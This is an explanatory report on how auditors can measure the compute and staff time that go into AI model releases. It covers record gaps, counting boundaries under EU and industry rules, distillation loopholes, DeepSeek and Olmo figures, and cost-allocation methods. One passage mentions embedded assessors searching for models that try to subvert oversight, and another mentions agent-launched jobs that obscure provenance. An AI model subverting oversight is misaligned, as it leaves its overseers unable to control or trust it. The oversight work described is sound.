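# Verifying compute and staff time spent on AI development when usage records are incomplete

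## Who needs these figures and what the records leave out

Every model an AI developer releases takes time on specialised chips and the work of skilled staff, both of which are scarce. Regulators, investors and outside safety assessors have growing reason to ask how many chip-hours and staff hours went into a release, and how many of those went into testing it for safety.

No single system at a developer records all the compute and staff time spent on a release. The software that assigns chips keeps a list of jobs, but those jobs may not be labeled with the release they were for. Payroll lists employees and their pay. Cloud invoices cover whole months and whole accounts. An auditor therefore has to combine records that different departments made for different purposes, then estimate what the combined records leave out.

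### How developers make a model, and what there is to count

Researchers first train many small models to find out which data, designs and settings work, and they discard most of these models. The developer then trains a *base model* in one large run that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Further training turns the base model into something people can use. Staff fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. One base model can lead to several releases, such as a chatbot in spring and a better coding version in autumn, so "the compute that went into the autumn release" has more than one reasonable meaning.

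Throughout development, evaluators give the model thousands of tasks to measure what it can do and whether it behaves safely, and every answer takes chip time to generate. After release, the developer serves the model to customers, sometimes on the same chips used to train it.

*Compute* means the amount of calculation that the chips do. Its fine unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The coarse unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip reserved or running for one hour (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the commonest kind of AI chip). One formula connects them:

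FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so at 40% utilisation one H100-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Developers often run several generations of chip side by side, so anyone adding up chip-hours must first convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents.

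The *unit of work* is the release or safety test to which someone wants to attribute resources. If a record links a job or a person's hours directly to it, an auditor can *trace* the resource. If several units of work shared the resource and no record separates them, the auditor has to *allocate* it by choosing a rule for dividing it among them. Two careful auditors should get the same figure when they trace a resource, but they can get different figures when they allocate it because more than one rule may be defensible.

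### What each record holds

| Record | What it contains | For whom | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Each job's user, start, end and reserved chips | Engineers who run the cluster | A reliable note of the job's purpose |
| Cloud invoices | Chip type, hours and price, by account | Finance | What ran on the rented chips |
| Chip inventories | Chips that the developer owns or leases, with locations and dates | Finance, data-centre staff | Who used the chips, and whether they ran at all |
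| Power meters | Electricity that a rack, hall or site draws | Facilities staff, the utility | Which jobs drew the power |
| Experiment trackers | A run's settings, code version and results | Researchers | Runs that nobody logged |
| Payroll | Pay, department, dates of employment | Personnel staff, tax authorities | What each person worked on |
| Calendars | Meetings and invitees | The staff themselves | Work outside meetings, and who really attended |
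| Code history | Who changed which lines, and when | Software engineers | Hours behind each change, and work that produces no code |

Scheduler logs are the natural place to start. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, can record each job's user, account, start and end times, and reserved resources. A job can reserve resources without using them. If it holds 512 GPUs while its code waits for data, it uses up 512 GPU-hours every hour but performs almost no floating-point operations. The log also records little about a job's purpose beyond a name typed in by the user and an account that may cover a whole team.

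Experiment trackers such as MLflow come closer to recording a run's purpose, because researchers use them to compare runs and have a reason to describe what they were trying. But somebody has to switch the tracker on, so many runs can be missing even when every entry is accurate. An auditor therefore has to test for completeness separately from accuracy.

Chip inventories and power meter readings are valuable because the team that reports a figure usually does not keep them, though they don't show what the chips were used for. Multiplying the number of installed chips by the hours in the period gives an upper limit on GPU-hours, and the electricity readings show roughly how heavily the site was used. An independently known total like this is called a *control total*. The parts must not exceed it and should add up to it. Payroll can serve as a control total for staff time. Code history cannot,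 because a one-line fix may have taken a week and an AI agent may have written a thousand lines in minutes.

A hypothetical developer with 10,000 H100s has a control total of 21.6 million GPU-hours over 90 days. The scheduler log covers 20 million of them. Jobs labelled for the new release used 5 million, jobs with other labels used 11 million, and the remaining 4 million are *unlabelled use*. The 1.6 million hours outside the log may be idle time or jobs run without the scheduler. If every label is right, tracing attributes 5 million GPU-hours to the release. The unlabelled jobs could raise that to 9 million, and narrowing the range would require evidence beyond the labels.

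### Where the gaps come from

Shared clusters cause many of the gaps in usage records. Dozens of teams draw on one pool of chips, and some jobs serve more than one project. A run that generates training data may supply several models, and one monitoring system may cover all of them. The pool also includes idle chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to audit how developers use their chips. It lists spare machines on standby, downtime and new racks not yet in service as idle compute that a developer would have to estimate separately.

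Engineers leave jobs untagged because tagging takes a moment and mostly benefits someone in finance. Where the system requires a tag, people reuse the last one, and a wrong tag does more harm than a blank because nobody thinks to check it. Cloud tags also generally do not apply to past charges, so a tag added in June will not attach to May's.

Some systems also delete their records automatically. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, deletes its event records after one hour by default. Prometheus, a common monitoring program, keeps measurements for 15 days unless the operator changes the setting. These defaults suit engineers fixing current faults, but an auditor who arrives six months after a release will find a *contemporaneous record*, one made at the time of the work, only if somebody exported it before it was deleted.

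More recently, AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) have made it harder to tell from logs who or what started a job, and why. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. When an agent starts a training job, the log may name a service account, or an employee who gave the agent a broad instruction the day before. Neither entry shows what the job was for. Dean and Larsen propose that each research job carry pointers to the agent that started it and to any jobs and agents that the job itself started, so that an auditor could trace the chain back to a person.

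Records of staff time are the least complete. Researchers and engineers are typically salaried, and US federal law does not require employers to record the hours of salaried professionals who are exempt from overtime rules. A developer can know exactly what a safety researcher earned in a quarter but have no record of how the researcher divided that time between two releases.

### Who uses the figures

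Some regulators base legal duties on compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so counts as posing systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so the developer can need a compute figure before training has finished. The Commission accepts estimates based on either chip use or the model's size and amount of training data.

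For the invented developer, 5 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation come to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the legal threshold, while 9 million come to about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above it. If the labelled jobs all trained the model, its legal status depends on what the unlabelled jobs were for.

A 2023 executive order required US companies to disclose large training runs, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* described, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run. Records of this later training are therefore as important as records of the original run, but they are likely to be messier because the work comes in many smaller jobs. Neither the EU threshold nor the Californian one depends on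 staff hours or on what a developer spent on safety tests. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find no duty to disclose the vast majority of the information they would like to see about how developers automate their own research.

Investors, journalists and the public mostly see resource figures in claims about safety. In August 2026, OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Readers can learn little from such a percentage unless they know which compute it is a percentage of and whether the company measured or projected it. The same is true of the compute allocation figures that Anthropic began publishing in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

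### The assessors whom developers agreed to admit

Since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders have been able to ask for the underlying records. On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no regulatory requirement, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The external auditor's task is to judge whether the controls work, not to count resources, but an auditor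 assessing whether a safety team can keep up with the models it tests will want figures for both compute and staff time.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and offers access for evaluators instead. If this arrangement holds, the public will learn about a developer's compute largely through people like METR's six embedded staff.

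Press accounts differ on how far METR's access goes. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* puts model architecture entirely off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes certain architecture details only as grounds for redaction. The difference matters for estimating training compute because one standard method starts from the number of parameters in the model.

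A separate METR project gives a better idea of what such access can yield. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that the team reviewed training compute, staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Outsiders can therefore get access to data of this kind, but they may not be able to publish all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

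On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research groups as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their assignments are narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to spend four months looking for models that try to subvert oversight, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of the resources it offers, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and talks with the staff responsible. Scheduler logs, invoices and payroll are not on the list, though its wording does not exclude them.

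Critics have focused on access to people. OpenAI in many cases approves the individual assessors and can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Limits on access to staff and messages would particularly hinder attempts to reconstruct staff time, because an assessor without timesheets has to rely on interviews and message histories.

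### Compute accounting since 2020

The idea of using compute records for audits predates all of these agreements. In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed what they called high-precision compute measurement in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They suggested that an auditor might notice that an organisation had more computing power available than it reported using on a project, and so uncover relevant unreported work. This is a control-total check. They asked one or more labs to account for the computing power of a single project in great detail and to report whether others could adopt the method.

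Brundage and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles to accounting for compute. Chips work at several levels of numerical precision, and a plain FLOP count treats an 8-bit operation and a 64-bit one as equal even though they need different hardware. Projects mix kinds of chip and build on models that someone trained earlier. The accounting also costs money, and Brundage and colleagues conceded that it was unclear how to measure its success.

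Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later argued for a general standard for measuring compute, comparing it to the accounting principles that let a company combine the books of several banks. It found that many large companies had built their own systems for logging compute by project and that the big cloud providers offered their own tools, but that measurement was inconsistent across the industry and sometimes even between divisions of one company. It called on the standards bodies NIST, ISO and IEEE to bring the companies together.

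Cloud billing has progressed furthest since then. The FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, whose first full version appeared in 2024, gives providers a common format for charges, but customers must still record what each charge was for. Methods for recording this are still at the proposal stage. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed fields for a developer's job log, including owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. Assessors also lack agreed methods. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Two months later, OpenAI also said that embedded evaluations had no standards, WXPR reported.

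## Deciding which work belongs to a model release

A developer can count every GPU-hour correctly and still give a misleading total if nobody has decided which jobs to include. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on language models that pass text through the same layers several times, is unusually open about what its compute figures cover. Its appendix lists the chip time for 16 training runs, taken from the researchers' experiment tracker, and the runs add up to the stated total of about 3,700 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. It also gives roughly 7,000 more hours for experiments that the team ran while developing the method but did not report. The compute behind the paper is therefore about 3,700 or 10,700 GPU-hours, depending on whether those experiments are included.

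Most developers publish only the smaller figure. An auditor won't find the missing 7,000 hours by rechecking the arithmetic, and so has to decide which work belongs to the release before opening the logs.

### Three boundaries

The narrowest boundary includes only the *final training run*, the training that produced the released model's weights (the numbers in the model that training adjusts). It covers the large initial run and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. This count shows what it would take to train the model again with the recipe already worked out.

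A wider boundary includes everything that contributed to the released model. If another model wrote some of the training text, the compute used to write it counts. Most legal thresholds for training compute use some version of this boundary.

The widest definition of the work behind a release covers *all research in the period*, including failed runs and projects that produced no useful results. It is the closest to what an investor sees in a research budget.

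Suppose the hypothetical developer with 10,000 H100s spent 3 million of its 5 million labelled GPU-hours on the final run. The narrowest count is 3 million. The widest is the scheduler's total of close to 20 million, minus any hours spent serving customers. The 4 million unlabelled hours need much less investigation for the widest count, because an auditor only has to separate research from customer service, without assigning each job to a release. Missing labels affect the middle count most, because it depends on knowing which jobs contributed to which model.

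Published figures often fall between these boundaries. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an openly documented model family, estimates that its 32-billion-parameter "Think" model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or about 1.38 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $2.75 million. The chips and days listed for training the base model account for only about 1.04 million of those hours. The rest covers later training, evaluations, time lost to faults, and chips the main run was not using during its first nine and a half days, when it occupied only half the cluster. The estimate also includes trying four learning rates (settings for how strongly each training step changes the model) side by side in one stage. It excludes the research that produced the recipe, which the team developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

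### What the published guidance counts

Three documents set out rules for what to include. The shortest is the *Issue Brief* published in 2024 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a third set of rules.

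| Work | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and discarded branches | Excludes discarded branches | Excludes them if only people learned from them | Exclude them if they never fed the final weights |
| Private synthetic data | No rule | Includes it, rejected samples too | Include it only if making it depended on the model's current state |
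| Public synthetic data | No rule | Excludes it | Exclude it if other models could reuse it |
| Teacher models | No rule | Excludes training them, includes running them to make private data | Include distillation in which the teacher supplies soft labels |
| Existing weights, open or not | Includes models that the developer combines and trains further | Includes their original training | Include them by default |
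| Evaluations and attack tests | No rule | Excludes them if purely diagnostic | Exclude them unless they feed training |
| Safety training | No exemption | Includes it if it updates the weights | Include it if it updates the weights |

All three exist to determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold, with compute used as a proxy for capability. This purpose explains some exclusions that would be odd in an account of resources. The Commission, for example, lets developers leave out tests for dangerous behaviour because testing does not make a model more capable. An assessor who wants to know how much compute went into safety tests therefore cannot start from a figure calculated for the threshold, because the developer may have properly excluded that compute.

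The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues use a narrower test. They count a computation if it directly updated the final model's weights, or if it created training inputs that depended on the model's state at that moment.

Erben and colleagues' example for the second question is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move in self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. They include the self-play because the moves came from the program's current play and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

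The two European documents differ most on synthetic data, meaning training material that a model generated. If a developer has a model write 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for all 100 if another developer's model could have learned from them just as well, arguing that nobody counts the resources used to make ordinary datasets either.

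An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to drop the synthetic-data requirement. It argued that developers rarely train on a whole generated dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the part they use. The Commission kept the requirement, but its rule partly resolves the objection, because a developer that also counts rejected samples does not need to isolate the accepted ones. The developer must still find the jobs that generated the data and decide how to treat a dataset used for several models.

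The Commission treats open resources unevenly. It exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. However, a developer who starts from someone else's published weights must include the compute used to train them. Both rules make sense for measuring capability, but the developer who reuses published weights did not pay for the original training. An account of what a release cost its developer should therefore list the inherited compute separately.

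Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Neither the Forum nor the Commission counts the repeated calculations, although they take up chip time. A GPU-hour total and a legal FLOP total for the same run can therefore imply different amounts of compute even when both are correct.

### The distillation loophole

In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The teacher may generate text for the student to train on, and may also supply soft labels, which give the probability of every possible next word instead of a single answer.

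Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^25 FLOP training a teacher and never releases it. Running the teacher to write private training data takes 2 × 10^24, and training a student on that data takes 4 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total is 6 × 10^24, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Including the teacher's own training would raise it to 3.6 × 10^25. The teacher is over the threshold by itself, but the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that it has no duties for a teacher it keeps in-house.

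This gap matters more than it did when legislators drafted the Act. At that time, pre-training (the large initial run) made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission also excludes the training of reward models from the count.

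There are good reasons to leave a teacher model out of the compute figure used to check a student model against a threshold, but the record should still include the teacher. One teacher may have dozens of students, and if its full compute were counted towards each one, a small model built to run on a phone would count as one of the most advanced in the world. A developer who distils from another company's model also usually cannot find out how much compute that model took to train. An auditor can name the teacher, state its compute separately if anyone knows it, and let readers decide whether to add the two figures.

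### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, contains the best-known figure of this kind. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, extending the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and later training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to $5.576 million.

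The report explicitly excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" from its figure. An ablation is a test in which researchers remove or change one component to see what difference it makes. The figure also omits wages, because it is chip-hours multiplied by a rental price. DeepSeek's number is thus a careful count for the final run only, equal to what someone who already had the training recipe would pay to rent the chips for that run. Quoting it as the cost of developing V3 is wrong because it leaves out the earlier research and the wages.

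*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimated the training compute from the model's size and training data, and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's count. Its dollar estimate was lower, at $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computation. The agreement on hours is good evidence that DeepSeek reported the final run honestly, but the method can't estimate how much research DeepSeek left out.

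Deciding which work to count is harder for DeepSeek's next well-known model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. That total excludes the 2.783 million GPU-hours spent on V3's base model, from which R1 started. Including them brings the total to about 2.93 million, some 20 times the reported figure. R1's cost table also omits preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips.

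V3 also depends on the R1 series, because DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into it from an R1-series model during V3's later training. If that teacher took as much compute as the published R1, its training cannot be in the 5,000 hours listed for that stage. Counting each job once would then put V3 and its teacher at about 2.94 million hours. Adding R1's full 2.93 million hours to V3's 2.788 million would give 5.7 million, which is wrong because the two models share a base model and the sum counts it twice. When models are used to train one another, an auditor should add up the distinct jobs behind a release rather than the totals published for each model, which may overlap.

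### One base model behind several releases

*Olmo 3* has a simpler lineage. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The update added about 113,000 GPU-hours to the more than one million used in the earlier work it builds on. If every release from the same base reported all the compute behind it, adding the reports together would count the base several times. It is safest to state inherited and added compute separately, and to divide the base among its releases only by an explicit allocation rule.

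The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model, so EU law does not provide a unit for separating one release from another. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, shows that the draft allowed a developer's own modifications to create a new model, while the final version rules this out. Only another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one, and only if it uses enough compute. The spring chatbot and the autumn coding version can therefore be legally the same model even though the developer lists them as separate releases.

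The difference could matter near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a chatbot version took another 0.6 × 10^24 and a coding version took another 0.7 × 10^24. The base model and the chatbot version together took 9.6 × 10^24, and the base model and the coding version took 9.7 × 10^24, but all the work on the "same model" comes to 1.03 × 10^25. The lifecycle rule suggests counting the larger total. The rule about compute that contributed to capabilities suggests counting the smaller ones, because fine-tuning the chatbot did nothing for the coding version. A developer would be wise to report both.

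The Frontier Model Forum proposes that when several variants of a base model exceed a threshold within a set period, such as six months, developers report only the best one. This would save a good deal of work for a regulator interested in peak capability. But it would leave an account of resources incomplete, because a variant that used a lot of compute or staff time and turned out slightly worse would never be reported.

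### An abandoned run whose lessons survived

A large training run might become unstable halfway through, leading the team to work out why, change a setting and start again from scratch. The Commission's guidelines exclude the first run from the count because it helped the final model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Forum's rule on discarded branches also excludes it.

The answer changes if the team restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, that it made before the trouble began. Training up to the checkpoint then counts because it is part of the released model's history, but the original run's later training does not. If the team instead used the broken model to generate private training data for its successor, the compute for generating that data counts even though the successor reuses none of the old weights.

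These distinctions are practical because an auditor can check them against files. Checkpoints and datasets leave records, and a developer who keeps them can show which earlier jobs the final weights came from. Lessons from earlier runs leave no comparable records, which makes the rule easy to exploit. A team that restarts from scratch with better settings may have relied heavily on a run that its total leaves out.

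Olmo 3's developers ran one stage of base training twice in parallel and merged the resulting models. Both runs count under the Commission's rules because both sets of weights went into the merged model. If the developers had kept the better model and deleted the other, only one run would count, even though both runs would have used the same total chip time.

The exemption is for lessons that humans learn, so it is unclear whether it still applies when an AI agent uses a failed run to design a better one. The Commission has noted that its list of exclusions may change as technology develops, and this exemption seems likely to be one of the changes.

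### Safety work that improves the product

R1's training data included 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness, with a separate reward model for each kind. DeepSeek used both to train the same model, and its cost table does not separate them. Some of that compute plainly went towards safety, but it also went towards making a chatbot that customers would want to use.

The threshold rules avoid the problem because they do not depend on motive. Training that updates the weights counts, whatever its aim, while purely diagnostic tests do not. A test stops being purely diagnostic when developers use its results to choose which checkpoint to keep, because it has then helped to shape the product. If they turn transcripts of attack tests into private training examples, the compute used to generate those examples counts toward the model's training compute.

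The Forum also excludes separate systems from a model's compute total. If a developer trains a safety filter separately and runs it alongside a chatbot, the filter counts as a different model, and its compute is not added to the chatbot's. This is sensible for judging what the chatbot can do, but someone asking what the developer spent to release it safely would want the filter included.

Counting safety resources requires classifying work by purpose, and splitting it into only "safety" and "capability" forces arbitrary choices. Three categories work better: work done only for safety, work done only for capability, and work that served both. The first gives a lower figure for safety compute, and adding the third gives an upper one. A useful test is to put work in the first category only if the developer would not have done it with a better product as the sole aim. When staff disagree, as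 they sometimes will, the work belongs in the shared category, even if the developer would prefer the first.

Some in industry worry that counting safety work discourages it. In its April 2025 consultation draft, the European Commission (2025) proposed that a company modifying someone else's model would add its own compute to the original total, where it could be expected to know that total, and take on systemic-risk duties if the sum passed 10^25 FLOP. The submission in the German lobby register warned that companies just below the threshold might then skip minor safety modifications. Companies with models very near the threshold would have that incentive, but a general exemption for safety work would create a worse one. Much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful, so developers would have a strong reason to label work that does both as safety work. If safety work is listed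 separately, a regulator can exempt it later and still have a record of it.

### Broad or narrow

The main argument for broad counting is that it closes loopholes. Developers decide where work happens, so they have an incentive to move it into activities that aren't counted. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that, whatever definition a regulator adopts, developers benefit from designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. They therefore recommend including every activity by default and making developers justify exceptions.

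Critics of broad counting can object that research has no clear starting point. V3 used two design features that DeepSeek had already tested in its predecessor, V2. Counting the research behind those features would mean including part of V2's budget, and V2 had predecessors too. A start date would limit how far back the count goes, but any date is arbitrary and a developer could plan around it. This objection is strongest against tracing the origin of ideas and much weaker against counting data, weights and teacher models, which are identifiable files and models produced by identifiable jobs.

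The main argument for narrow counting is that the result is easier to verify. A final run consists of a few very large jobs, so two auditors with the same logs should get the same answer, and an outsider can check it against the model's size and data, as happened with V3. Narrow counts also take less work to produce. Erben and colleagues would not require detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it, because estimates are rarely more precise than that.

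A figure that everyone can reproduce may still leave out most of the work, though. *DeepLoop*'s reported experiments were about a third of the total. Narrow counting also becomes less informative as developers shift effort from the final run to generating data and training teacher models, so a falling count could mean only that the work has moved.

Under either side's argument, an auditor can report several figures instead of a single number. A statement for a release can start with the final run, then list the data generation and other work that contributed to it, then teacher models and inherited models, and then abandoned and exploratory work, with evaluations shown separately. The auditor can give a confidence level for each line. Readers who need a figure to compare with a threshold can use the lines their regulator specifies, and the uncertain lines at the bottom don't affect the well-supported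 ones at the top.

### Staff time needs its own boundary

None of these counting rules covers human labour, and they work badly when applied to it. The Commission's guidelines exclude compute spent on a failed experiment if its only use was what people learned from it. Learning from failed experiments is a large part of a researcher's job, so an auditor who excluded staff hours on the same basis would leave out much of the work behind the release.

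V3's pre-training lasted less than two months, but the people who designed its architecture had done much of their work before it began. A staff count that covers only the final run would mostly capture the engineers who kept the chips running. The count has to start earlier, at a point the auditor can tie to a document, such as the project's approval or the first assignment of staff to it.

Some of the labour is also missing from payroll records. For R1, human annotators rewrote an earlier model's reasoning in a more conversational style, then checked the examples that another model produced from those rewrites. If a contractor employs such annotators, their hours appear only in the contractor's invoices, and possibly not even there.

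A workable boundary for staff time would include everyone who worked on the release or its tests within the window, even if their attempts failed, and would name the contractors it covers. Managers, security staff and the engineers who run the cluster support every project, so their hours belong in a shared pool. The auditor should set these rules before asking anyone how they spent their time, because people who know which answer would suit the company may remember their work in a way that fits it.

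## Dividing shared compute and costs among several models

Much of the work that goes into one release usually goes into others too. Suppose a developer makes two releases, A and B, from one base model. Fine-tuning and testing took 6 million GPU-hours for A alone and 2 million for B alone. The work they share, which was training the base model and running experiments, took another 92 million. The logs are complete and every label is correct, so the total is exactly 100 million GPU-hours. An auditor could still attribute anywhere from 2 million to 94 million of those hours to B, depending on the rule for dividing the shared work.

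### Tracing, causal allocation and conventional allocation

The auditor can trace 8 million of the hours to one of the two releases. To divide the remaining 92 million, the auditor needs an *allocation key*, a quantity such as chip-hours, tokens or headcount that determines each release's share. Not every key reflects cause and effect. To test one, the auditor can ask whether the shared total would have changed if one release had used more or less of that quantity.

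A shared testing service passes this check. Suppose the teams behind A and B send test questions to one service. If B's team doubles the number of tokens it uses (the fragments of text that language models read and write), the service needs more chip time. Dividing the service's chip-hours between A and B in proportion to tokens is therefore a *causal allocation*, and the auditor can check it against a week when B's team ran no tests. However, writing a token usually takes more chip time than reading one, and a large model needs more chip time per token than a small one, so a plain token count can misstate each model's share.

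Base training fails the check because it would have taken the same number of hours if the developer had cancelled B. Any division of those hours between A and B is a *conventional allocation*, which people can agree on but cannot derive from how the developer used the chips.

Companies often divide shared costs by a convention, such as equal shares, even when they can measure what caused the costs. The FinOps Foundation's *How to Build a Generative AI Cost and Usage Tracker* describes splitting the cost of reserved AI capacity among several applications either equally or by the tokens each one used. Equal division is simpler, but it overcharges the applications that use the fewest tokens.

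### Activity-based costing and its time-driven form

Factory accountants have long had to divide shared costs among products. Many did so in proportion to labour hours, which worked badly once machines did most of the work. In *activity-based costing*, which became popular in the 1980s, the accountant lists the activities that use the shared resource, such as setting up machines or inspecting goods, and estimates what each one costs. The accountant then divides each activity's cost among the products according to how much of that activity each product needed. On a GPU cluster, the activities might be preparing data, running small experiments and testing models.

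The weak point of activity-based costing is the cost of each activity, which accountants often estimate by asking staff how they divide their time. *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing* (Kaplan and Anderson, 2003) proposed a simpler version. Kaplan and Anderson wrote that the original method irritated employees, and that many companies had abandoned it because it was expensive, took too long to introduce and did not capture how complex their operations were. Surveys can also hide idle time, because people report percentages that add up to 100. The products then absorb the whole cost of a resource even if it stood unused for a third of the month.

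As Kaplan and Anderson describe it, the time-driven version requires the cost of an hour of capacity and the number of hours each piece of work needs. Martin's summary of the method explains that managers estimate those hours directly, without first assigning costs to activities.

Suppose the developer of models A and B reserved 150 million GPU-hours for $300 million, but repairs, maintenance and restarts left only 120 million usable. Each usable hour then cost $2.50. Suppose also that each run of a safety test takes 400 GPU-hours. If A's team ran the test 50 times and B's team ran it 20 times, the tests cost $50,000 for A and $20,000 for B. When runs differ, a *time equation* can adjust the hours counted for each one, for example by adding 150 GPU-hours if the model uses software tools.

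This approach suits compute because schedulers already record how long jobs last, so engineers can time a sample of runs instead of filling in surveys. But the standard times go out of date. If A is larger than the model the engineers timed, 400 hours will be too low. An auditor can catch the error by multiplying the standard times by the number of runs and comparing the result with the total the scheduler logged for testing.

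Neither version of activity-based costing can divide the base model's training between the two releases, because each release needed every hour of it.

### Idle and reserved capacity

The developer paid for 150 million compute hours, but its jobs used only 100 million. The cost of each hour used depends on how the other 50 million are accounted for.

| Capacity that the $300 million is spread over | Hours | Cost per hour | Cost of the 100 million hours used | Cost of unused capacity |
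|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical: every reserved hour | 150 million | $2.00 | $200 million | $100 million |
| Practical: hours realistically available | 120 million | $2.50 | $250 million | $50 million |
| Normal: hours the developer usually uses | 100 million | $3.00 | $300 million | None |

*Cost Accounting and Production Capacity*, a textbook chapter, recommends practical capacity in most cases. Theoretical capacity overestimates what an organisation can realistically produce, while normal capacity hides the cost of idle machines. Switching from theoretical to normal capacity raises the cost of every release by 50% without changing its GPU-hours. An auditor comparing two developers' costs should therefore check which capacity each one used.

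This calculation is easy to get wrong. The FinOps Foundation guide raises the price per token when reserved capacity is partly idle, but not by enough. At 50% use, its formula assigns only 75% of the bill, so $7,500 of a $30,000 monthly charge would be missing from the applications' costs. Comparing the sum of those costs with the invoice, which serves as the control total, would reveal the gap.

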